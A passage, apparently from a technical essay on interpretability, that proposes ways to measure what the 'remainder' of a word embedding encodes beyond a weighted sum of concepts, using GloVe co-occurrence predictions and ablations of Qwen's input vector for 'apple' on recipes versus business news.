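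Remainders can't be compared between contexts in a static word embedding, because each word has only one remainder. In a language model, one could compare the remainders of "apple" in a thousand recipes with those in a thousand business reports.

Static embeddings also have no later layers in which to measure the effect of leaving out the remainder. But GloVe's vectors are trained to predict the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, so we can measure the effect on those predictions instead. If we replace the main vector for "apple" with its weighted sum of concepts, the prediction for "cider" changes by exactly the dot product of the remainder and the neighbour vector for "cider".

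If that dot product is 0.7, removing the remainder roughly halves the predicted count, since e^0.7 is about 2. A list of the neighbours whose predicted counts change most would show which contexts the concepts fail to explain. The baseline could be differences between the vectors of pairs of unrelated words, scaled to the length of the remainder. Evenly spread random changes would be as misleading here as they were for GPT-2.

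One can run both kinds of test on the input vectors of a language model. For example, one could replace Qwen's fixed vector for "apple" with a weighted sum of concepts, then run the model on recipes and business news. If its predictions got worse mainly on the recipes, the remainder would contain something about the fruit that the weighted sum left out.
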